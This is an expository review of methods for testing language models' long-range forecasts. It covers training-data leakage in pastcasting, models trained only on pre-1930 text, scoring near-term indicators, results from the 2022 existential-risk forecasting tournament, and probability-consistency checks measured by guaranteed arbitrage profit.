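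In Tetlock's earlier, shorter-range results, experts' accuracy moved towards chance as forecasts reached further ahead, but it stayed well above chance. Their discrimination score, where zero means no discrimination, fell from 0.027 for forecasts of one or two years to 0.021 for those of mostly three to five years. The review uses these results to correct the common belief that expert forecasts are no better than chance after five years.

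### How later knowledge reaches a model

In pastcasting, a tester asks a current language model to answer a question as if it were an earlier date, such as 1997. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the tester picks a past forecast date and a question that has since resolved, lets the model search only an archive of material published before that date, and scores its probability against the outcome. Pastcasting produces hundreds of graded forecasts in an afternoon. BTF-3, discussed in a later section, is one example of a pastcasting question set.

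The scores measure forecasting ability only if the model has no information from after the forecast date, and training data is the hardest source of such information to control. Paleka and colleagues point out that developers publish a model's knowledge cutoff to warn users about stale answers, not to support tests of forecasting. The stated cutoff may cover only the first stage of training, while later stages add newer material, and a model's knowledge can extend a few months past it. The release date is a safer limit, provided nobody has since added news to the hidden instructions the model receives.

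Search can also leak information from after the forecast date. A page first published in 2015 may keep that date after someone updates it in 2020, and a search engine may rank old articles by what later turned out to matter. *OracleProto* (2026) describes a system that restricts searches by date, checks the content of the results for leaks and audits the answers afterwards. An archive frozen before the forecast date avoids most of these problems.

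The choice of questions can give away answers even when neither the model nor the archive contains later information. Someone who writes questions today "as of 2016" knows which subjects became important. Asking whether a new coronavirus will close the world's schools by 2021 hints at the answer, since few people would have thought to ask that in 2016. Using questions that people wrote at the time avoids this problem. Tetlock's questions from 1988 and 1997 qualify, but current models have been trained on text that reveals outcomes such as North Korea's 2006 nuclear test.

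### Why a ten-year test measures memory

A clean test can't cover a longer period than the time since the model's training data ended, which is short for current models. According to *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), the training data for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended on 16 February 2026, so in early December 2026 its longest clean test covers less than ten months. Of the twelve models in that study, gpt-oss-120b has the oldest cutoff, June 2024, which allows a test of about two and a half years. A clean ten-year test of GPT-5.6 Sol won't be possible until 2036, when few people will still be interested in how well it forecasts.

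To score ten-year forecasts now, a tester has to have the model forecast from 2016 or earlier, and its training data may include every outcome. Even partial recall distorts the result. Suppose a model recalls the outcomes of a fifth of the questions and gets a Brier score of 0.15 on the rest, the same as Tetlock's forecasters got on questions about borders 25 years ahead. Its overall score will be 0.12, a fifth less error without any better forecasting. The model would lose this advantage on a question about 2060, because it has no outcome to recall.

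*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found that telling a model to ignore what it knows, with an instruction such as "use only knowledge available before January 1, 2023", systematically fails to reproduce real ignorance. The study tested nine models on 477 questions from forecasting competitions. It compared forecasts on events before each model's cutoff, made under such an instruction, with forecasts on events after the cutoff, which the model had not learned about. It recommends against using events from before the cutoff at all. One would expect this result, because an instruction changes the model's input, but what the model learned in training stays in its weights and can still influence its forecast.

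How much a leak improves scores varies. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gave models dated central-bank texts and found that a date alone was enough for the larger modern open models to recall economic outcomes. But this recall brought no measurable gain in an exercise that estimated current economic figures as they would have looked at the time, though the study notes that such tests have few data points and could easily miss one. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (2026) used forecasting models retrained each year. On American data, versions trained on data from after the forecast date typically did worse than the version whose training data stopped just before it.

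So a model whose training data covers the forecast period doesn't necessarily score better, at least on noisy numerical series. But a war or an election is probably much easier to recall than one month's economic figures, and long-horizon questions tend to be about large, well-documented changes. On such questions, a tester should assume that the model has already learned the answer unless its training data rules that out.

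### Models trained only on old text

A vintage model is trained only on text written before a chosen historical date. If the filtering works, the model has no information about later events, just as a current model has none about 2060, but researchers can immediately check its fifty-year forecasts against the historical record. Three recent projects have built such models with billions of parameters.

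| Model | Parameters | Training text | Text ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 |
| Ranke-4B (a family) | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | 1913 to 1946, depending on the version |

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents the largest of the three, trained on English books, newspapers, journals, patents and legal cases. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, built almost entirely from digitized books in Harvard's library. A team of economic historians built Ranke-4B. Its several end dates would let a tester compare forecasts made before and after the First World War.

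Levine and colleagues made a first attempt to measure how well Talkie anticipates the future. They took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day" and calculated how surprising each was to the model. Average surprise rose for events after 1930, particularly in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

### Why surprise isn't a forecast

The curve measures how surprising the text of each description is to the model, so it does not show whether forecasts get worse with distance. Surprise is measured in bits per byte, which is the sum of the negative base-2 logarithms of the token probabilities, divided by the length of the text in bytes (roughly its number of characters). A 100-character description with a surprise of 1.2 bits per byte therefore has a probability of 2 to the power of −120, or less than one in a trillion trillion trillion. This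 is the probability of those exact characters in that order, not the probability of the event they describe.

The probability of a description is roughly the probability of the event multiplied by the probability of that wording if the event occurs. In bits, the two parts add up. If one event had a 50% chance and another had a 1% chance, the second event's lower probability would add 5.6 bits, or only 0.06 bits per byte over 100 characters.

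Unfamiliar words can lower the probability a model gives a description far more than the unlikelihood of the event does. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained small models on Polish text published up to 1918. For the largest model, vocabulary from after 1918 took about 3.1 bits per byte more to encode than period vocabulary in matched sentences, while modern Polish models showed no such gap. If the gap is similar in English, a single new ten-letter word adds about 31 bits to a description, over five times as much as lowering the event's probability from 50% to 1%. A model trained on text up to 1930 could give a moon landing by 1969 a high probability and still give the word "astronaut" a very low one.

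A question's style can affect a model's accuracy even when the words are old. Luo and colleagues had a current model rewrite everyday multiple-choice questions in nineteenth-century prose, keeping the task and its difficulty the same. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, while the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%. The "On This Day" descriptions are in modern journalistic English, which puts Talkie at a similar disadvantage regardless of what events it predicts.

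The shape of Talkie's curve is therefore hard to interpret. The rise in the 1950s and 1960s may reflect the arrival of words for nuclear weapons, television and space travel as much as a limit on foresight. Levine and colleagues also acknowledge that Talkie picked up some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany from documents that were misdated or edited later. This leakage could have made events of the 1940s less surprising than they should be, and so made the rise in the 1950s look steeper. The plateau might mean that events forty and eighty years ahead are equally hard to foresee, or just that the vocabulary had stopped becoming more unfamiliar.

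Luo and colleagues ran a similar test on 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines. The vintage models' surprise was higher overall after their cutoffs, while a modern model's stayed almost flat, which is good evidence that the cutoffs kept later text out of the vintage models' training data. But the vintage models' surprise began to rise for events that happened shortly before the cutoffs, so some of the rise has nothing to do with forecasting. Perhaps people had not yet written much about those events.

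### What a scored test would look like

A better test would compare the probabilities Talkie gives to two sentences that differ only in the outcome, such as one saying that Germany will be at war with France in 1940 and another saying that it will be at peace. Most of the effect of unfamiliar style would cancel out. The tester could also ask the conversational version for percentages and ranges, as one does with a current model. The closest match to the 2060 question would be a 90% interval for the world's population at the start of 1964, thirty-three years after Talkie's training text ends.

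No published study seems to have done this and scored the answers. Levine and colleagues plan to measure how forecasting improves with a model's size and declines with distance in time, and Luo and colleagues suggest retrospective forecasting as future work. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a Brier score of 0.157 for Talkie, but that score measures how well the model represents a period, not how well it predicts later events. The study compared the probabilities that models gave to real answers from texts of 1831 to 1930 with those they gave to wrong or anachronistic alternatives.

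For now, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that in Talkie's answers, a second world war is unlikely and 2026 is a world of steamships and railroads. Talkie has also learned details of that war, so its answer shows how little one can learn from a single conversation. A low probability for the war might also have been reasonable in 1930. Active History's *The Archive is Not a Toy*, a critique on a historians' site, objects that the developers assert Talkie's predictive abilities without giving other researchers enough to reproduce the experiment. This is too harsh, since the developers call their chart an early attempt, but the critics are right that nobody should cite it as proof of foresight.

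### How much such a test could prove

Unlike Tetlock's forecasters, vintage models can answer thousands of questions at every distance from one year to ninety, as many times as the tester likes, so a study could measure how discrimination and interval coverage change with distance. Researchers have also trained smaller models with a new cutoff for every year since about 2000. A tester could already score the earliest of these on 25-year questions, and could compare models with consecutive cutoffs to see how each year of news changes the forecasts.

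The main weakness is that vintage models are unreliable even about history before their cutoffs. Luo and colleagues tested several of them on famous events from that period. Talkie gave the right year and correct details for 34.5% of the events, and TypewriterLM for 6.2%. A model this weak on history will probably forecast badly too, and its failure would reveal little about a current model's abilities. Part of the problem is the quality of the scanned text. Levine and colleagues found that training on ordinary machine transcriptions was 30% as efficient as training on human ones, and about 70% as efficient after simple cleaning. They estimate that they can gather enough old text to train a model like the original ChatGPT, which would be a large improvement but still years behind current systems.

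Date filtering works well but misses some later texts. In the same tests, models showed some knowledge of at most 0.9% of the events after their cutoffs. That is reassuring, although a model that recalls few events from any period will also show few leaks. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's knowledge of the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a series that began before 1913, whose later volumes carried the series' starting date. Kocur found 13 scans from an online library's collections of modern, in-copyright books, none of which had been flagged by their recorded dates. A small leak can do more harm than its size suggests, because later texts mention the most famous events most often, and testers are likely to ask about those events.

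Training a vintage model to converse introduces more modern influence. Levine and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude models to judge Talkie's answers and to hold practice conversations with it, and they acknowledge that this shapes its behaviour anachronistically. Luo and colleagues limited their model's training answers to words from the historical source passages. This is safer, but their model was less able to follow instructions than Talkie on one of four measures. A tester could compare the forecasts of Talkie's conversational version with those of its base model, which was trained without Claude.

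The last limit is the shared history described in the first section, which better data won't remove. A thousand questions about 1931 to 1964 depend heavily on the Depression, the Second World War and the Cold War. Using different cutoffs helps a little, but only four separate 25-year periods fit between 1913 and today. Tests on those four periods could reveal a large error, such as 90% intervals that contain the truth a third of the time in every period, but not whether a 55% forecast for 2060 should have been 45%.

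## Can a nearer event stand in for a distant one?

A nearer event can stand in for only part of a distant one. Its outcome shows whether a forecaster was right about the next few years, but not whether they were right about how those years will affect 2060. Results so far from a large 2022 tournament on threats to humanity show no link between accuracy on near-term questions and any particular view of the long run.

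### How proxy resolution works

In proxy resolution, the tester chooses an indicator, an event that will resolve soon and seems to bear on the distant question. The forecaster estimates the probability of the indicator, and the probability of the distant event if the indicator occurs and if it doesn't. When the indicator resolves, the tester scores the indicator forecast. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) use the example of whether climate change will kill or displace more than two billion people by 2100. Anyone forecasting the answer would want to know the average global temperature in 2040, though it won't settle the question.

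Suppose a model gives the distant event 10%, the indicator 20%, and the distant event 30% if the indicator occurs. These numbers fix the remaining one, *x*, because the two conditional forecasts have to average 10%:

0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × *x* = 0.10, so *x* = 0.05.

The variance of the distant outcome is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which is also the Brier score the model should expect for its 10%. Learning the indicator's result would move the forecast to 30% or 5%, and the variance of that move is

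0.2 × (0.30 − 0.10)² + 0.8 × (0.05 − 0.10)² = 0.010.

The indicator therefore removes about 11% of the variance on average (0.010 out of 0.09), even though it would triple the forecast if it occurred.

The 11% is also only the model's own estimate. The model's 20% forecast for the indicator gets a Brier score of 0.64 if the indicator occurs and 0.04 if it doesn't, and neither score depends on the 30% or the 5%. Suppose two other models also give the indicator 20%. One gives the distant event a 2% chance if the indicator occurs and 12% if it doesn't, for a weighted average that is also 10%. The other gives 50% and 40%, for a weighted average of 42%. All three models would get the same score, although their forecasts differ on how likely the distant event is and on whether the indicator makes it more or less likely.

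Once the indicator has resolved, a tester can check whether the forecaster moves to the promised 30% or 5%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest doing this with their own forecasters when questions begin to resolve in 2030. The check would show whether people meant their conditional forecasts, but not whether those forecasts were right. Testing the 30% itself would require the outcomes of many similar distant events.

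### How much real indicators reveal

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 and asked what events would change their estimates. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then judged how likely the events were and how each result would change their own estimates.

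The study measures uncertainty by entropy instead of variance. For a probability *p*, entropy in bits is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*), which is 1 at 50% and 0 at 0% or 100%. An indicator's value is the share of the distant question's entropy that learning the indicator's result would remove on average. The worked example would score 14%.

The best real question, which scored 6.34%, was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffectual. The best question with a 2030 date scored 3.55% and was about AI systems restricting people's lives on a large scale, for example by freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for over a year. None of the ten popular questions taken from forecasting platforms scored above 0.28%. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms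 (p = 0.025).

Careful selection helps, but even the best indicator would leave more than 93% of the uncertainty unresolved. This is partly because someone who puts a disaster at 1% should expect at most a one-in-ten chance of ever seeing evidence that raises their forecast to 10%. Otherwise, their later forecasts would average more than 1%. The figures also measure only what would change the minds of eight people, who made some of their forecasts in under a minute. If those people are wrong about how an AI disaster would unfold, the highest-scoring indicators may be poor ones.

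Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public forecast four of the most informative indicators, along with the chance of extinction given each possible result. The indicators will resolve over the coming decades, but the conditional forecasts can't be graded until the extinction question resolves, and it runs to 2100. One forecast in each pair will never be graded because its condition won't be met.

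### Can models choose good indicators?

Interviewing experts is slow, and a language model can write indicators in seconds. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, tested eight models on 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For each question, the models read the same news articles and wrote one yes-or-no indicator that should resolve within a given period of up to 30 days. Another model looked up the indicator's result and date, and the researchers measured how far the market price moved between the day before and the day after. If the price went from *p* to *p*′, the score in bits is

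*p*′ log₂ (*p*′ / *p*) + (1 − *p*′) log₂ ((1 − *p*′) / (1 − *p*)).

A move from 50% to 57% scores about 0.014. If prices are sound forecasts and the indicator caused the move, the average score over the indicator's possible results equals the entropy that the indicator removes. The researchers can therefore estimate the average value of a model's indicators even though they see only one result for each.

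Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.016, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.014 and GPT-5.4 0.013. They were the only models that did significantly better than picking a moment at random, which would have scored 0.007. The largest move in each period, which nobody could have known in advance, averaged 0.129. Nearly two thirds of the indicators resolved "no" because nothing happened in time, and these results usually moved prices very little.

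Small differences in wording greatly affected an indicator's score. One market was on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre in October 2025 would be back by the end of the year. Claude's indicator was whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek V3.1's was whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. When police arrested two people, the market's probability rose from about 24% to 43%, and Claude's indicator scored 0.135 bits. DeepSeek's scored 0.002 bits because the charges came four days later, after traders had already reacted. The prompt in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) guards against vaguer indicators by requiring two contradictory premises and allowing only objective facts.

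Dai and colleagues also checked the indicators against what finally happened. They told three other models how each indicator had resolved and asked them to forecast the market question. With Claude's indicators, the average Brier score improved from 0.198 to 0.176. This is better evidence than price moves are that the indicators help predict outcomes, though the questions were about the coming months. GPT-5.4's indicators helped much less. Many of its highest-scoring ones were about announcements and statements of intent, which moved prices but did little to predict the outcome. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* similarly reports that questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved "no".

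A tester could have a model write the indicators for a question about 2060 in the same way, but could rarely score them by price moves because few such questions have an active market.

### Does splitting a question into parts help?

A model can also forecast several indicators itself and use the results in its main forecast. The study of machine-written questions tested this on 500 questions that resolved within about three months. An agent wrote three to five subquestions for each, GPT-5 researched and forecast them, and Gemini 3 Pro made the final forecast with and without this material. The subquestions improved the Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132. Forecasts made with subquestions scored better in 94.4% of random resamples of the questions.

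The improvement came entirely from calibration. The miscalibration part of the score fell from 0.026 to 0.008, but discrimination also fell, from 0.091 to 0.083, so the model separated events from non-events slightly less well. The version with subquestions also used more research, some of it two days newer. A fairer test of whether the splitting itself helped would give the plain version the same amount of extra research.

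Some ways of splitting a question make forecasts worse. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), a superforecaster's prompt based on conditional odds ratios reduced accuracy, although the study used models that are now old. Small errors can compound across steps. If an event requires five steps, each with an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, its probability is 33%. If a model estimates 70% for each step, its forecast will be 17%. Distant events often involve more steps than near ones. A list of steps can also leave out other routes to the same result.

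Splitting a distant forecast into parts still helps testers judge it, because some of the parts resolve early. A model might base a 55% chance that the world will have ten billion people in 2060 on forecasts of African fertility in 2030 and Chinese deaths in 2032, and a tester can grade those two forecasts within a few years.

### Grading a "when" forecast one year at a time

A forecast of when something will happen can be partly graded without a separate indicator. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance of happening in 2027, 10% in 2028 and 80% later or never. If 2027 passes without the event, the log score for that year is ln 0.9 = −0.105. The chance for 2028 is then 10 out of the remaining 90, or 11.1%, and if 2028 also passes without the event, the score for that year is ln 0.889 = −0.118. The two scores add up to ln 0.8 = −0.223, which is the score for an initial forecast of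 an 80% chance of no event by the end of 2028.

The running total is also the best final score the forecaster can still get. If the event comes in 2029 and the forecaster had given that year 4%, the final score is ln 0.04 = −3.22. The Brier score doesn't add up this way. Its penalties for the two quiet years are 0.010 and 0.012, a total of 0.022, whereas the penalty for a single 20% forecast covering the whole period would be 0.040. A tester who uses the Brier score can therefore change the result by dividing the period into shorter ones.

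Suppose two forecasters gave an event a 5% and a 40% chance of happening by a certain date, and it didn't happen. Their Brier scores are 0.0025 and 0.16, and their log scores are −0.05 and −0.51. The outcome favours the first forecaster by only 1.6 to one, because the first gave it a probability of 95% and the second gave it 60%. If they had made the same forecasts about ten unrelated events and none had happened, the evidence would favour the first by about 99 to one.

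Until an event happens, forecasters who expected it later score better, and one who said "never" scores perfectly. The tester should therefore fix the date of the check in advance and include events that have already happened as well as those that haven't. Even then, the score covers only the years that have passed. If two forecasters both gave an event a 5% chance of happening by 2030, they get the same score that year, even if one gives it a 90% chance by 2060 and the other 6%.

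### What the 2022 tournament found

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants, who were superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, answered questions about both the next few years and the rest of the century. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run, and that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's forecasts. Near-term results might have shown which group to trust.

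By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and specialists answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. A sample of the educated public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

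Individual forecasters didn't beat either of two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

AI progress surprised both groups. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to what happened.

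| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions on 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four outcomes depended on how fast AI improved, so together they are only slightly stronger evidence than one of them alone, which would favour the experts' forecasts by between two and four to one. If the outcomes were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to one. Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Superforecasters expected direct air capture to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

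The institute then compared each participant's near-term accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that no relationship exists. With at most 169 people, each correlation has a margin of error of at least 0.15, and a score based on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill. If only half the variation in those scores reflected skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.21. Still, the results don't support a claim that more accurate forecasters are either more or less worried about these risks.

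Rapid AI progress is an indicator like the one in the worked example. We can use its arrival to score forecasts of progress, but not to test the experts' belief about how much progress raises AI risk. So the experts' better record on AI progress doesn't show that their higher estimates of the risk deserve more credit.

The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most work. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by nine to one, but a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to one.

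### Why a good short-range record may not carry over

The success of the simple rules helps explain why near-term accuracy revealed so little about the long run. The institute attributes the rules' success partly to questions about unlikely events that didn't happen and slow trends that continued. A forecaster does well on such questions by expecting more of the same. Disagreements about 2100 are largely about whether and when the trends will break, and a few years without a break hardly help settle those disagreements.

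Sarma and colleagues give further reasons in their review of AGI forecasts. Near-term questions usually have precise terms, while people define AGI in different ways. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, but the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. They also find no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI researchers, who know the subject, and how much to give superforecasters, who know how to forecast. The 2022 tournament provides a little evidence on this, but only for questions up to three years ahead. The review also cites an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had already failed.

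The 25-year forecasts that Tetlock and colleagues scored are more encouraging. On both nuclear weapons and borders, comparing specialists with non-specialists after five years led to the same conclusion as comparing them after 25. But the five-year and 25-year forecasts covered the same countries and the same kind of event, and a country that tested a bomb within five years also counted at 25, so the results overlap. They support using a forecaster's short-term record to judge its long-term forecasts on the same slow-moving subject, but not using a record on product launches and elections to judge forecasts about the state of the world in 2060.

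### When an indicator stops tracking its target

An indicator chosen today may lose its connection with the distant event before it resolves. Sarma and colleagues describe one cause, Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good once people optimize for it. MMLU, one of the tests in the 2022 tournament, is an example. GPT-3 scored about 43% on it in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% by 2023, close to the human experts' 90%. Many later models score in the high 80s, so the test hardly distinguishes them. GPT-4 also correctly guessed a missing answer option 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the questions in training.

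A forecaster who gave a low probability to a high MMLU score may therefore have been wrong about AI progress, about how hard developers would work on that test, or both. The Olympiad result is better evidence of progress because the competition has new problems every year. Even a sound test can be hard to interpret, since a system that beats people in 80% of subjects could be close to general intelligence or far from it, depending on what the other 20% requires.

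People's reactions can also change how well a nearer event predicts a distant one. A warning sign may prompt governments to act, making the disaster less likely, so that a forecast of a 30% chance of disaster given the sign turns out too high. The best indicator in McCaslin and colleagues' study partly avoids this problem by including an ineffectual response in the question. Forecasts can also bring about what they predict. Moore's law began as an observation about computer chips, then became a target that the industry used to plan its investment.

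Testers can guard against this by using several indicators that could fail for different reasons. Karger and colleagues recommend early-warning signs that correlate strongly with the distant outcome but weakly with one another. Ten AI benchmarks would be a poor set, because developers can optimize for all of them at once. Testers should also write down in advance what would make an indicator invalid, such as most leading models scoring within a few points of one another.

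Indicators that form part of the distant answer are safer still. Everyone who will be over 34 in 2060 is already alive, and each year's births and deaths directly change the population in 2060. If a model forecasts five million too many births every year, the error will add up to about 165 million people over thirty-three years, less those who die in the meantime. A tester could detect such an error by the early 2030s, although births in 2028 can't show whether the model is right about fertility in 2045.

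## Do a model's forecasts obey the laws of probability, and does that predict accuracy?

Language models' forecasts often break the laws of probability. On questions that resolve within days or months, the models that break them least tend to be the most accurate. Anyone can check for inconsistency without waiting for an outcome, so it is a useful warning sign for distant forecasts. But a forecaster can be perfectly consistent and badly wrong, and several attempts to make a model's forecasts consistent have left them no more accurate.

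### Why contradictory forecasts can't all be right

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, wanted to find errors in tasks where people can't tell whether a single answer is correct. One of their examples is the 2026 football World Cup. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning, it should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, because a team must survive the group stage to win. If it gives only 40%, we can tell before the first match that at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though not which one.

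They also tested the idea on chess, where programs already play far better than people. Rotating or mirroring a position without pawns or castling can't change who should win. Yet in 0.6% of such cases, the engine Leela Chess Zero changed its evaluation by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. Giving the engine eight times as much search cut its failures to between a third and a seventh of what they had been. So a very strong system can still give inconsistent evaluations, though less often as it gets stronger. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were much less consistent in their forecasts. For example, they sometimes predicted that a sporting record would be weaker in a later year, which is impossible.

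The table gives the rules behind six consistency checks. F(P) is the probability the model gives to P.

| Check | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 | 55% for more than ten billion people in 2060 requires 45% for ten billion or fewer |
| Paraphrase | F(P) = F(Q) if they mean the same | "Over 10,000 million people" must also get 55% |
| Consequence | F(P) ≤ F(Q) if P implies Q | More than nine billion people must get at least 55% |
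| And/or | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) | If two countries have 60% and 50% chances of shrinking, and there is an 80% chance that at least one will, there is a 30% chance that both will |
| Conditional | F(P) × F(Q if P) = F(P and Q) | A 20% chance of a great war, and a 30% chance of ten billion people if it comes, require 6% for both |
| Expected evidence | F(P) = F(P if Q) × F(Q) + F(P if not Q) × F(not Q) | With those figures and 55% overall, the chance of ten billion people without the war must be about 61% |

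*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) uses these six checks and four more. Two of the four set upper and lower limits on F(P and Q) and F(P or Q). The third requires F(P or Q) to equal F(P) plus the probability of Q without P. The fourth extends the conditional rule to a chain of three events.

### Measuring a contradiction as a guaranteed profit

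The gap in percentage points is a poor guide to how bad a contradiction is. Paleka and colleagues instead imagine a bettor who replaces the forecaster's probability on each question with a different one. When the question resolves, the bettor receives the improvement in the log score, which is ln(bettor's probability ÷ forecaster's probability) for the outcome that occurred. If the bettor's probability scored worse, this is a loss. The arbitrage measure is the largest total profit that the bettor can guarantee however the questions resolve.

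Suppose the forecaster gives an event a probability of *a* and its negation a probability of *b*. The bettor replaces these with *p* and 1 − *p*. If the event happens, the total profit over the two questions is

ln(*p* / *a*) + ln(*p* / (1 − *b*)),

and if it doesn't, the profit is

ln((1 − *p*) / (1 − *a*)) + ln((1 − *p*) / *b*).

Raising *p* increases the first profit and reduces the second, so the bettor can guarantee the most by choosing the *p* that makes them equal. Solving for it and substituting it back gives a guaranteed profit of

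*V* = −2 ln(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*)).

When *a* and *b* add up to one, the two square roots are *a* and 1 − *a*, so the logarithm is zero and the bettor cannot guarantee a profit.

| Event | Its negation | Total | Guaranteed profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 110% | 0.010 |
| 89% | 1% | 90% | 0.057 |
| 1% | 99.9% | 100.9% | 0.005 |

In the first row, the bettor changes the forecasts to 45% and 55%. The first two totals both miss 100% by ten points, so they would be equally bad by most of the measures that Fluri and colleagues used. But the forecasts in the first row imply fairly close odds on the event, 1 to 1 and 2 to 3, while those in the second imply odds of about 8 to 1 and 99 to 1. The arbitrage measure depends on the odds, so it is nearly six times as large for the second row.

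Paleka and colleagues count a set of forecasts as failing when the profit is at least 0.01, roughly the level in the first row. Some threshold is necessary because a model's answers vary between runs, but this one is too lenient for forecasts of catastrophe. In the third row, the model gives a risk of 1% in one answer and implies 0.1% in the other, yet the pair passes despite this tenfold difference. For rare events, a tester should also check the ratio of the two probabilities.

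The measure also gives a precise sense in which such forecasts can be wrong, even though nobody can find the correct probability of a single event in 2060, as the first section explained. If the guaranteed profit is positive, another set of probabilities would get a better combined log score in every possible future.

### Are more consistent models more accurate?

To find out, Paleka and colleagues collected 242 questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold that resolved between May and August 2024. They also had language models use news articles to write another 1,000 questions that resolved in July and August. GPT-4o then combined these into sets of related questions and rejected sets that didn't have the right logical structure. It also scored how relevant the questions were to each other, to avoid pairing unrelated ones, such as questions about a company's value and Sri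 Lanka's rice harvest.

The forecasters were versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1, o1-mini and o1-preview, some tested with and without written reasoning. Most answered 5,000 sets, 500 for each check, with every question asked separately. The expensive o1-preview answered only 50 sets per check. The table gives the correlation between a forecaster's average guaranteed profit and its Brier score. A positive number means that forecasters with larger contradictions tended to be less accurate.

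| Check | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chain of conditionals | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Limits on "P and Q" | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And/or | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| "P or Q" as P plus "Q without P" | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| Limits on "P or Q" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
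| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The two conditional checks did best on both sets of questions, so their success is probably more than luck. The individual correlations are much less certain, because they come from only 14 forecasters on the platform questions and 12 on the news questions, and several of those are the same model with a different prompt. Even if all the forecasters were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0.76 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.92, and from about 0.2 to 0.9 for the correlation of 0.71. For negation on the news questions, it would run from −0.8 to 0.3, which is too wide to show that forecasters that contradict themselves are more accurate, though the data do show that a negation check alone is an unreliable guide to accuracy.

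General ability could explain part of the link, since a more capable model may be better at both logic and forecasting. Paleka and colleagues correlated the models' error rates on the college questions in the general knowledge test MMLU with the same Brier scores. The correlation was 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The ten checks combined did only slightly better, at 0.62 and 0.49, although the conditional checks did much better. A second measure, which divides the size of each contradiction by the random noise expected in the forecasts, reached 0.85 and 0.66 for the ten checks combined. Still, someone choosing between a strong model and a weak one learns less from the checks than the raw correlations suggest. A study would have to compare models of similar general ability to measure what the checks add.

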